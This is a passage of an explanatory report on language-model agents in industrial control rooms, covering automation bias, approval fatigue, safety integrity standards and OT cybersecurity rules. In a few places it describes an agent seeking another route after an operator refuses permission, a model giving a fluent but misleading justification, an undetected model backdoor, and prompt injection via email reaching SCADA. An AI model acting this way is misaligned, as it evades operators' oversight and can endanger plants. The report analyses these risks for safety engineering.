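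To get this right, the operator needs time to look into the request and information that doesn't come from the model, such as the mode and level on the HMI. They need to know what manual mode does at this tank. They also need the authority to refuse, which may be weak if managers bought the agent to save time and question every refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. After a refusal, this agent might ask to raise the fill-start level from 40% to 65%, which would also start the pumps.

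A request rarely contains enough information to judge it. A request to start pump 2, for example, doesn't include the PLC's mode, which determines what the command will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the same general point about agents.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It produces two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an operator approves the switch to manual although the HMI shows nothing wrong with the tank. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. For example, an operator might let the tank run low because the assistant hadn't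 mentioned the falling level.

Some of the clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

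| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group answered correctly less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these percentages don't carry over directly to a hospital, let alone a control room.

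In at least one randomised study, physicians also showed automation bias when a language model advised them, even when the model was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics, where physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the model's text, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

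### When the model gives a good reason

A language model can also justify its proposal. The agent at the waterworks might add, "Manual mode is needed because the controller is cancelling start commands." The PLC is cancelling them, but the explanation omits that it is doing so because the tank doesn't need filling. An operator who finds the cancelled commands in the log may feel no need to check the tank.

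It is uncertain how much fluent writing lowers an operator's chance of catching a bad recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to check.

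Explanations can help too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at judging its plans. The study was preliminary and used formal planning problems, in which a person can check each step against fixed rules. An explanation is probably most useful when it points the operator to something they can check on the HMI.

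### The ironies of automation

Automation can also weaken the skills that operators need to supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators must monitor the process and take over when the controls fail, but get little practice at running it themselves.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

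Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The operator of the example tank has five minutes to act if both pumps fail to stop at 85%.

Constant monitoring isn't a realistic alternative. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

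Bainbridge also argues that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person checking them has "an impossible task". This applies less to a language model that proposes one pump start at a time, since a competent operator can work out whether the tank needs filling. But operators may pay less attention as models improve. In the PLC test by Hofmann and colleagues, an operator who approved all of GPT-5's actions without looking would have been right 96% of the time.

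Bainbridge writes that operators react more slowly when they follow instructions than when they work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, training them on a simulator. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Honeywell now promotes its control-room assistant partly as a way to pass on the knowledge of retiring workers. This could help new operators learn or leave them dependent on the assistant.

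### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The engineer in veganmosfet's SCADA scenario had stopped reading them and clicked "always accept".

Users of coding agents do the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a request to write "1" to a tag called P2_CMD wouldn't tell an operator what the change would do to the equipment. These were all reports of harm, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

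The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when in a hurry. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users still pay attention, since they interrupt agents more often even though they approve more actions automatically. This way of working suits tasks that can be undone, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but a waterworks can't recover water that has overflowed.

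*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well people screen an agent's actions. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

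| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The people who set rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control.

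Some approvals may have been sensible. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Trained operators might also be stricter about pump commands than volunteers are about a simulated lounge pass. However, those volunteers had only 18 decisions to make, averaging about eight seconds each, and an operator could face many more over a shift.

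### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose the waterworks' agent makes one wrong proposal per shift and the operator catches 90% of them. On average, one error gets through every ten shifts. If the catches are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten shifts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three shifts a day, about 110 errors would get through in a year. At a catch rate of 60%, close to the best result in Yan's experiment, the total would be about 440.

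Operators are unlikely to miss errors fully independently. An operator who doesn't know that manual mode disables the automatic refill will miss that error every time the agent makes it. A second reviewer who also caught 90% of errors would reduce the uncaught errors to one in a hundred shifts if the two missed errors independently. If both relied on the same explanation from the model, the improvement could be much smaller.

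Many of these errors would do little harm, since the tank has a level switch and an operator may notice a problem after approving a command. But the arithmetic shows why approval alone is a weak safeguard against a command that could do serious damage.

### Alarm floods and summaries

Control rooms already have a similar problem with alarms. The main alarm management standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, its international counterpart. Under both, an alarm should tell the operator about an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Engineers are expected to review each proposed alarm, set its priority, and record its cause, the right response and the consequence of doing nothing.

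At the waterworks, "pump 2 has started" needs no response, so it belongs in a log. A high-level alarm at 85% would sound at the end of every normal fill, and operators would learn to ignore it. With both pumps running, an alarm at 94% would leave only 30 seconds before the switch trips. An alarm at 87% would sound only if the pumps had failed to stop, and would leave four minutes to respond.

An alarm flood occurs when a serious fault sets off many alarms at once. A common threshold is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. The emergency Kroposki describes, with 1,000 alarms an hour, would produce about 167 in 10 minutes.

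A language model could make a flood of alarms easier to understand. If the radio link to one site fails and triggers 60 alarms, the summary "site 3 has lost communication" is more useful than the full list. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports a test in which a language model read 31 live measurements from a laboratory loop built for reactor research. The model correctly attributed a power output of zero to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. It also flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous.

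A summary might leave out the one alarm that matters. Suppose tank 1 switches to manual while the 60 communication alarms are coming in. A summary that mentions only site 3 would be accurate, but an operator who relied on it wouldn't know that tank 1 had stopped refilling. The operator might also miss that alarm in the full list, so the summary isn't necessarily worse than having no assistant. It would be safer for ordinary software to keep the highest-priority alarms on the screen, whatever the model writes.

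### When decision support helps

An experiment in a simulated control room supports giving priority to the alarms themselves. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to deal with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed results from 87 of them, in four groups. The first group had a basic alarm system, and each later group had one more form of help: prioritised alarms, then on-screen procedures, then AI support. The AI detected the fault early and showed the fault's possible consequences and a shortened list of recovery steps. The researchers don't describe it as a language model.

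In the two simpler scenarios, participants with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those who had only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third, which included an alarm flood, the only clear difference was that those with AI support acknowledged more alarms. Participants with prioritised alarms were less likely than those with the basic system to let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm during the flood. With only about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

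These results differ from earlier work that Bainbridge describes, in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator but not in a simple control task. This may be because an autopilot takes over part of the work, while advice gives a busy operator more to read. Bainbridge cites another study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

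Early warnings could ease this problem by giving operators more time. Honeywell reports 5 to 10 minutes' warning, which would give operators at the example tank 9 to 14 minutes to respond instead of 4. That is enough to check the HMI and perhaps call a colleague, provided few of the warnings are false.

### Running the plant by hand

An operator who rejects the software's advice, or loses the software altogether, may have to run the process without it. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, reports that only 15% of survey respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, conducted the survey, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

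*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey that asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode without centralised SCADA or a distributed control system. Of the respondents, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know. Operating this way is more demanding than using the manual mode of the example PLC, which still takes commands from SCADA.

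The answers are self-assessments. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, also notes that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. SANS found in 2023 that 56% of organisations had a documented plan, tested in exercises, for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The 2023 question was different, so the two figures don't show a decline.

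In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at severe risk, which suggests that many plants have little spare capacity. The survey didn't measure the effect of AI on manual skills. In a separate survey of security executives, every respondent expected production to continue if the office IT network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet only 58% of the executives' incident exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part, although they are the people who would have to operate those controls.

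## Could a language model meet the standards for safety functions?

At present, a language model couldn't credibly take over a safety function such as the switch that cuts power to the waterworks' pumps at 95%. The international standards require evidence of how rarely a safety function fails and how carefully it was developed, and engineers have no accepted way to produce that evidence for a language model. Using a model for ordinary control is easier to justify, because a conventional safety function can still act if the model makes a mistake. But the model may trigger the safety function more often, and the plant has to allow for that.

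### From a hazard to a safety function

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety functions that use electrical or electronic equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. IEC (2026) issued a complete set of its parts in June. Both standards cover functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

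Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the events that could harm people, property or the environment and estimate how likely and severe each one is. If a risk is too high, they reduce it in a set order of preference: a safer design, then protective devices, then information for users. This order appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. At the waterworks, a safer design might include an overflow pipe that carries excess water to a drain. The level switch is a protective device, and a warning in the operators' manual is information for users.

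Each safety function addresses a particular hazardous event. For example, "cut power to both pumps at 95%" addresses an overflow. The safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose the PLC fails to stop the pumps once in 10 years, and the waterworks will accept one overflow in 1,000 years. Each PLC failure places a demand on the switch, which then has to act. The switch can therefore fail on no more than one demand in 100, the highest failure rate that SIL 2 allows.

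Hardware can fail at random, as when a contact corrodes, and engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of identical parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, installation or instructions. If an installer sets the switch to trip at 105%, the switch will fail on every demand until somebody corrects the setting. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. They look random only because nobody knows when an input that exposes a fault will arrive, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

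A safety function also has to be independent of ordinary control. If the switch used the PLC's level sensor, a sensor stuck at 80% would stop the PLC from turning off the pumps and also disable the switch. A technical text on industrial heating equipment in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh requires protective systems to have sensors separate from the process controls' sensors. The two systems may exchange operating information only if this can't compromise safety. By the same rule, a connector could read whether the switch had tripped but shouldn't be able to change the trip level.

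### How much testing would the numbers take?

IEC 61508 defines the SIL bands by the probability of failure per demand for functions that get at most one demand a year, and by the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or get more frequent demands.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculated how many hours of failure-free operation would give 95% confidence that a function meets the upper limit of each band. The table converts those hours into years of operation on one unit.

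| SIL | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 342 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

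The demand figures follow from the chance of n correct responses in a row, which is 0.99ⁿ if a function fails on 1% of demands. This chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 consecutive correct responses give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. For any small failure probability p, 95% confidence takes about 3/p demands without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the number needed for 1% from about 300 to about 470. For 99% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test needs about 460 demands without a failure.

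The same rule applies to time. To be confident that the failure rate is below one per million hours, testers need about 3 million hours of operation, or 342 years on one unit. A thousand units could accumulate those hours in 125 days, but only if they were identical and worked under the same conditions.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, showed that testing quickly becomes impractical as the permitted failure rate falls. If a system may fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions, observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

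They also found an exception that matters for safety functions. Testing takes less time if a program rarely gets an input in use but a tester can supply inputs quickly. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same level. A language model that replies in three seconds could work through 300 simulated tank emergencies in 15 minutes.

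Some models already fail rarely enough in tests to meet the numerical limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, which requires a failure rate below 10%. In the PLC test by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-5 mini got 49 of 50 commands right and asked for confirmation on the other. In a safety function, asking would count as a failure, because the pumps would keep running. One failure in 50 still gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But this result would not count as evidence for a safety function, because the commands were routine changes to values such as a motor speed.

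### Why a clean run of tests isn't enough

The arithmetic is valid only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a developer who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure, more than twice what 99% confidence requires. But future inputs must also have the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood couldn't see how anyone would show this for an operating system. A vendor who cited a billion successful chatbot conversations would have the same problem.

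A single unusual input can invalidate the result. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software looks reliable because that combination never appears in its operating records, but it fails whenever the combination occurs in its new application. A backdoor in a language model could go unnoticed in the same way.

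The waterworks also has no record of 300 real emergencies to test with, and at one demand every 10 years, collecting them from one tank would take 3,000 years. Engineers would have to invent the cases, and they might leave out the one that actually occurs, such as a failed sensor combined with a misleading alarm and an unusual flow. TR 5469 suggests giving rare but serious events extra weight in tests, in proportion to their risk, which makes the tests more useful but doesn't help with events nobody thought of.

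The software also has to stay the same and start each demand from a known state. When a provider updates a model, the count of successful tests goes back to zero. A model could start from a known state if the runner cleared its context after every demand, but an agent with long-term memory carries information from one demand to the next.

A language model's random word choice is another difficulty, because Ladkin and Littlewood's method assumes that the same input always gives the same output. This difficulty may be less serious, since testers could still estimate a failure rate if each demand had the same chance of failure, independent of the other demands.

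Attackers are a more serious problem because, as with prompt injection, the model's average failure rate means little once they find an input that makes it fail. The mechanical level switch doesn't process text, so attackers can't make it fail with text in an email.

Some software suits statistical testing. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of nuclear protection systems that return to the same starting state each time they finish. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Plants that only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore's argument has some merit even for language models, because a test that finds too many failures can rule a model out, although passing the test is much weaker evidence in the model's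 favor.

### Can repairs or a second model rescue the figures?

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try to predict programs' reliability from how quickly they improved as programmers fixed the bugs that tests revealed. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. Had that trend continued, the program would have reached the reliability Butler and Finelli wanted after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

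Engineers have less reason to expect a steady trend in a language model. In ordinary safety software, they can usually add a measure against one risk and test it separately. But TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can affect a model's behaviour towards other risks. Training a model to recognise a stuck sensor might therefore make it worse at recognising a leaking pipe.

Another idea is to let three models vote, but the benefit is usually calculated by assuming that they fail independently. Under that assumption, if each model is wrong with probability p = 4%, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.5%. This would move the system from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

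Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Language models can also fail together. Four of the five models in the PLC test got the same command wrong, so a majority vote among any three of them would not have produced the right answer. That command alone would have given any such vote a failure rate of at least 2% in the test.

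Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can reveal shared failures in programs of low or moderate reliability but can't show that shared failures are rare enough for life-critical use. A vote between language models may be especially weak evidence if they were trained on similar data.

### Evidence about how people built the software

Because of these limits, IEC 61508 relies heavily on the development process. A safety function's SIL includes a reliability target, and its software inherits part of that target. Developers have to use recommended methods for specifying, writing and checking the software, but they don't have to demonstrate that it meets its target. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd and think developers should do both. They cite two 1993 papers, this one by Butler and Finelli and another by Littlewood and Strigini, for the view that statistical evidence alone is rarely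 enough.

For a conventional program, the process leaves evidence that an assessor can follow. At the waterworks, the specification requires the pumps to stop at 85%, a line of the PLC program compares the level with 85, and a test shows that the outputs switch off. If the program fails, an engineer can trace the fault to one of these steps.

A trained model has nothing equivalent to that line. According to TR 5469, the training data replaces the formal specification, so there is no separate statement describing each behaviour. Many tests for ordinary software depend on the program's structure matching the problem's, and work poorly or not at all when it doesn't. A language model can generate a fluent explanation of why it would stop the pumps, but the reasons given may not be what produced its decision.

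One way around this is to take a useful rule from a model and write it as ordinary software. TR 5469 includes this option for knowledge that engineers have extracted and validated. For example, a model might detect that the level in a tank always rises in a particular pattern before an overflow. Engineers could check the pattern, program a fixed limit and assess that limit under the existing standards, and the model would no longer be involved.

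### What the standards allow for AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before today's language models existed. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard's software part does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. IEC registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, in June. It is also revising the annex on software that is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood called the annex's earlier guidance sparse and sometimes misleading.

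The new edition refers to AI in terms of software technology classes, which come from TR 5469:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards aren't enough, but other known methods can fill the gap.
- Class III covers AI for which no known methods can provide the required safety properties.

A simple formula whose numbers an engineer has checked could be class I. TR 5469 describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or III. A large language model probably belongs in class III, since nobody can fully analyse its parameters or state in advance how it should respond to every possible input.

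*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, contains a draft scope for Part 1. The draft includes class I software and allows class II if developers also meet the requirements of a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It also allows a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could therefore sell a SIL-rated computer that runs a language model, but the rating would apply only to the computer. BSI's draft scope for Part 3 also mentions classes II and III, but doesn't make clear what developers of class III software would have to do.

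TS 22440 will build on TR 5469. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project in May 2024. A committee voting or comment period on Part 3, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026. BSI says the specification covers AI inside safety functions, AI that helps to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system's mistakes.

TR 5469 also grades AI by its relation to the safety function:

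| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automatic decisions | A model replaces the level switch |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make automatic decisions | A model reports faults in the switch |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A model drafts the program for a safety controller |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent's mistakes make the switch trip |
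| D | Stays outside and can't affect it | A model summarises exported tank levels |

At level D, the AI can't affect the safety function, so the existing standards apply to every class. TR 5469 identifies no suitable set of measures for class III at levels A1 to C. If language models are in that class, replacing the level switch with one would be unacceptable. Even an agent that controls the pumps from outside the safety function would need stronger separation or further justification.

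This assessment is cautious and dates from 2024, and TR 5469 presents its table as an example of a classification, not as a ban. Better methods of explanation could move some models from class III to class II, but higher test scores alone wouldn't be enough.

### A conventional function as guard

The case for using learned components in control is that they don't need to be as reliable as a safety function if something else prevents the worst outcome. TR 5469 covers AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function, and regards a system that can tolerate a failure as preferable to one that relies only on better AI. It describes having a conventional controller take over from the AI when something goes wrong, and setting fixed limits on the AI's commands. An agent could then look for a cheaper pumping schedule while the PLC and the level switch kept the tank within safe limits.

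This can work well for the tank because stopping the pumps stops the level from rising. But some chemical reactions keep producing heat after a valve closes, so the guard has to act early enough to keep the process safe. If the limits are too tight, the AI ends up copying the limiter and adds nothing. A person can also act as the guard, but TR 5469 notes that human supervision sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add to it.

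The guard's SIL doesn't apply to the model. If the level switch meets SIL 2, the waterworks has evidence about the switch but none about the agent's pump commands. The switch's rating also doesn't guarantee that overflows will remain rare, because that depends partly on how often the switch has to act.

At the waterworks, the PLC's failures place one demand on the switch every 10 years. If the switch fails on one demand in 100, an overflow occurs about once in 1,000 years:

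0.1 demands a year × 0.01 failures per demand = 0.001 overflows a year

Now suppose an agent sometimes switches the PLC to manual and fails to stop the pumps, so that the switch has to act once a year. The switch is as reliable as before, but an overflow now occurs about once in 100 years. To restore the original safety, the waterworks would need a safety function that failed on no more than one demand in 1,000, the highest failure probability SIL 3 allows. The agent may therefore save electricity but require a more expensive safety system.

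If the agent left the pumps running on every fill, the switch would become the tank's normal control, which could have to act every day. Engineers would then have to assess the switch by its dangerous failures per hour. In any case, they need to limit how often the agent can cause a trip before they can rely on the switch's rating.

A model can also reduce demands on a safety function. An assistant that correctly warns of a failing PLC gives an operator time to stop the pumps before the level reaches 95%. Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant had far fewer emergency shutdowns under language models than under basic control, although it had none under conventional supervisory control. This benefit is easiest to accept when the safety case doesn't rely on it. If the waterworks installed a less reliable switch because it expected the assistant to prevent most trips, the assistant would become part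 of the safety case and would need its own evidence.

The guard also has to match the hazard. The level switch, for example, can't stop an agent from letting the tank run empty. A new hazard analysis should identify that event, and the waterworks might then add a separate low-level device that starts a pump. The analysis should also cover the agent's access to other equipment, because the agent might be able to use the same tool to close a valve or change a chemical dose, and the level switch can't prevent either.

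The analysis should also cover deliberate interference. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already requires engineers to consider security, and BSI's draft scope for the new Part 1 requires them to consider malicious and unauthorised actions. If an attacker could make the agent start the pumps repeatedly, an analysis that counts only the agent's mistakes would underestimate the number of demands. IEC 61508 doesn't specify how to protect against such an attacker, and refers engineers to another series of standards, IEC 62443.

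## What do cybersecurity standards, official guidance and law require?

The main security standards and laws for industrial plants don't specifically ban language models from sending commands to equipment. Most of them predate such models and treat the software connecting a model to the plant like any other software that can communicate with equipment. The owner has to limit what this software can do, know who is using it and be able to run the plant without it. Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers language models directly and is stricter, but it is voluntary.

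### How IEC 62443 divides a plant

IEC 61508 refers engineers to the IEC 62443 series for security. That series covers all kinds of industrial control systems, and plants follow it voluntarily unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The owner begins with a risk assessment and divides the plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. At the waterworks, the PLC, SCADA server and HMI could form a control zone, and the office computers could form a business zone. The link that carries historian data to the office would be a conduit. The owner puts safety equipment in a separate zone where possible.

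The owner then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, according to the kind of attacker it has to withstand:

| Security level | What the zone has to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated methods, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
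| 4 | Sophisticated methods, extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

These levels measure resistance to attackers. They are unrelated to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, although both scales run from 1 to 4.

The distinction between level 2 and level 3 is based on the assumption that few attackers understand control systems. An owner might have chosen level 2 for a small waterworks because attackers with that knowledge were unlikely to target it. AI has weakened that reasoning, as the attack on the Monterrey utility showed. Owners who set their target levels before such tools existed should probably review those levels.

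IEC 62443 gives different duties to owners, integrators and suppliers. The owner runs the security programme, sets the target security levels and decides which risks to accept. Integrators, who design and install the system, must work securely, for example by controlling remote access and removing temporary accounts. Suppliers must follow a secure development process and build in the functions that a given level requires. A supplier might sell a connector capable of level 2, but if the integrator gives the language model every tool in the project, the installed system may fall short of that level.

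This division doesn't clearly cover AI providers. If a control-system vendor builds a language model into its product, the vendor is the supplier and has to manage the risks of components from other companies. But if an engineer at the waterworks links a general chatbot to the SCADA server, the engineer becomes the integrator, and the company that trained the model may not know that a plant is using it. In that case, nobody has taken on the supplier's duties for the combined system.

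### Where a cloud model fits

If the waterworks uses a model in an AI provider's cloud, the model is in an external zone that the waterworks doesn't control. The connector could sensibly go in a small zone of its own, with one conduit to the cloud and another to the SCADA server. The owner can then set different rules for each conduit, and could allow the connector to read 40 tags and write none.

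The series' main technical part for whole systems, IEC 62443-3-3, dates from 2013 and groups its rules under seven foundational requirements. A cloud model makes each of them harder to meet:

| Foundational requirement | What the plant has to do | Difficulty with a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Identify every person, program and device | The SCADA log may show only the connector's account, not who asked for the action or what text led to it |
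| Use control | Enforce the permissions of each user | One connector may serve many people and many jobs |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes to software and data | The provider may change the model without the plant's approval |
| Data confidentiality | Protect sensitive information | Plant data leaves with each request |
| Restricted data flow | Separate the zones and block unnecessary traffic | Any command has to come in from an outside network |
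| Timely response to events | Keep logs and act on them | Part of the record is on the provider's servers |
| Resource availability | Keep essential functions running | The internet link or the provider's service can fail |

Least privilege, the principle of giving each user only the permissions its job requires, conflicts with the main attraction of a general assistant, that engineers can ask it anything. An owner can list the tags an alarm assistant needs but not those needed by an assistant with no fixed job, so the installer may be tempted to allow access to all of them.

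The rules on data flow also require a control system to be able to block ordinary messages from outside, such as email, because they can carry malicious files. If an assistant has access to both email and SCADA, an attacker can defeat the purpose of this rule through prompt injection, even though the email itself never enters the control zone.

At level 3 and above, the plant must be able to block all communication across a zone's boundary, which the standard calls island mode. The waterworks can do this safely only if the PLC is in automatic or an operator is ready to take over the pumps.

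Level 4 adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. A language model would be a poor choice for either approver, since it could make the same mistakes as the model that proposed the action. The standard also forbids security measures that prevent essential functions, so an approval step must not delay an operator who needs to stop a pump in an emergency.

Another rule requires the system to check the form and content of commands. This check would catch an attempt to set the tank's stop level to 850%, but it would catch a setting of 98% only if an engineer had set a limit below that.

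### NIST's guide and the rules for the North American grid

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82) adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to OT, with separate selections for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Federal agencies must apply the underlying controls to their own systems, but private utilities use the guide voluntarily. The guide has no rules specific to language models.

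NIST recommends a buffer network between the office and plant networks, so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other. A language model used in the office could read a copy of the historian there without contacting the SCADA server. This arrangement suits a model that explains past events, but not one that has to send commands.

In the United States and much of Canada, companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). US fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards don't cover waterworks and generally don't cover local electricity distribution networks.

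Whether the main CIP rules cover a piece of software depends largely on whether its failure or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. CAISO's Genie, which checks the next day's outage requests, probably doesn't meet this test. A tool such as SEA-IT, which can change the output of power stations once an operator approves, probably would. An assistant that only summarises live alarms is harder to classify, because operators who depended on it might miss an emergency if it failed.

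For the more important systems, utilities have to define a secure perimeter, route outside connections through controlled access points and block all traffic they haven't specifically allowed. People with electronic access need training and a seven-year criminal record check. Utilities also have to record each system's configuration and authorise changes to it. A utility could probably meet these requirements with a model on its own servers, provided it treated each new version as a change that needs authorisation.

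The cloud is more difficult because the CIP standards assume that a utility can identify the devices its control software runs on and the people who can reach them. A cloud provider moves software between shared machines, which its own staff maintain. Since 2024, revised rules have made it easier to store protected information about grid systems in the cloud if the utility controls who can read it, but they don't offer a practical way to run a major control system there. NERC started a project in 2023 to write rules for cloud services.

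Kroposki and Khuhro give conflicting accounts of whether the rules allow cloud services, possibly because the answer depends on whether the cloud holds information about the grid or helps control it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

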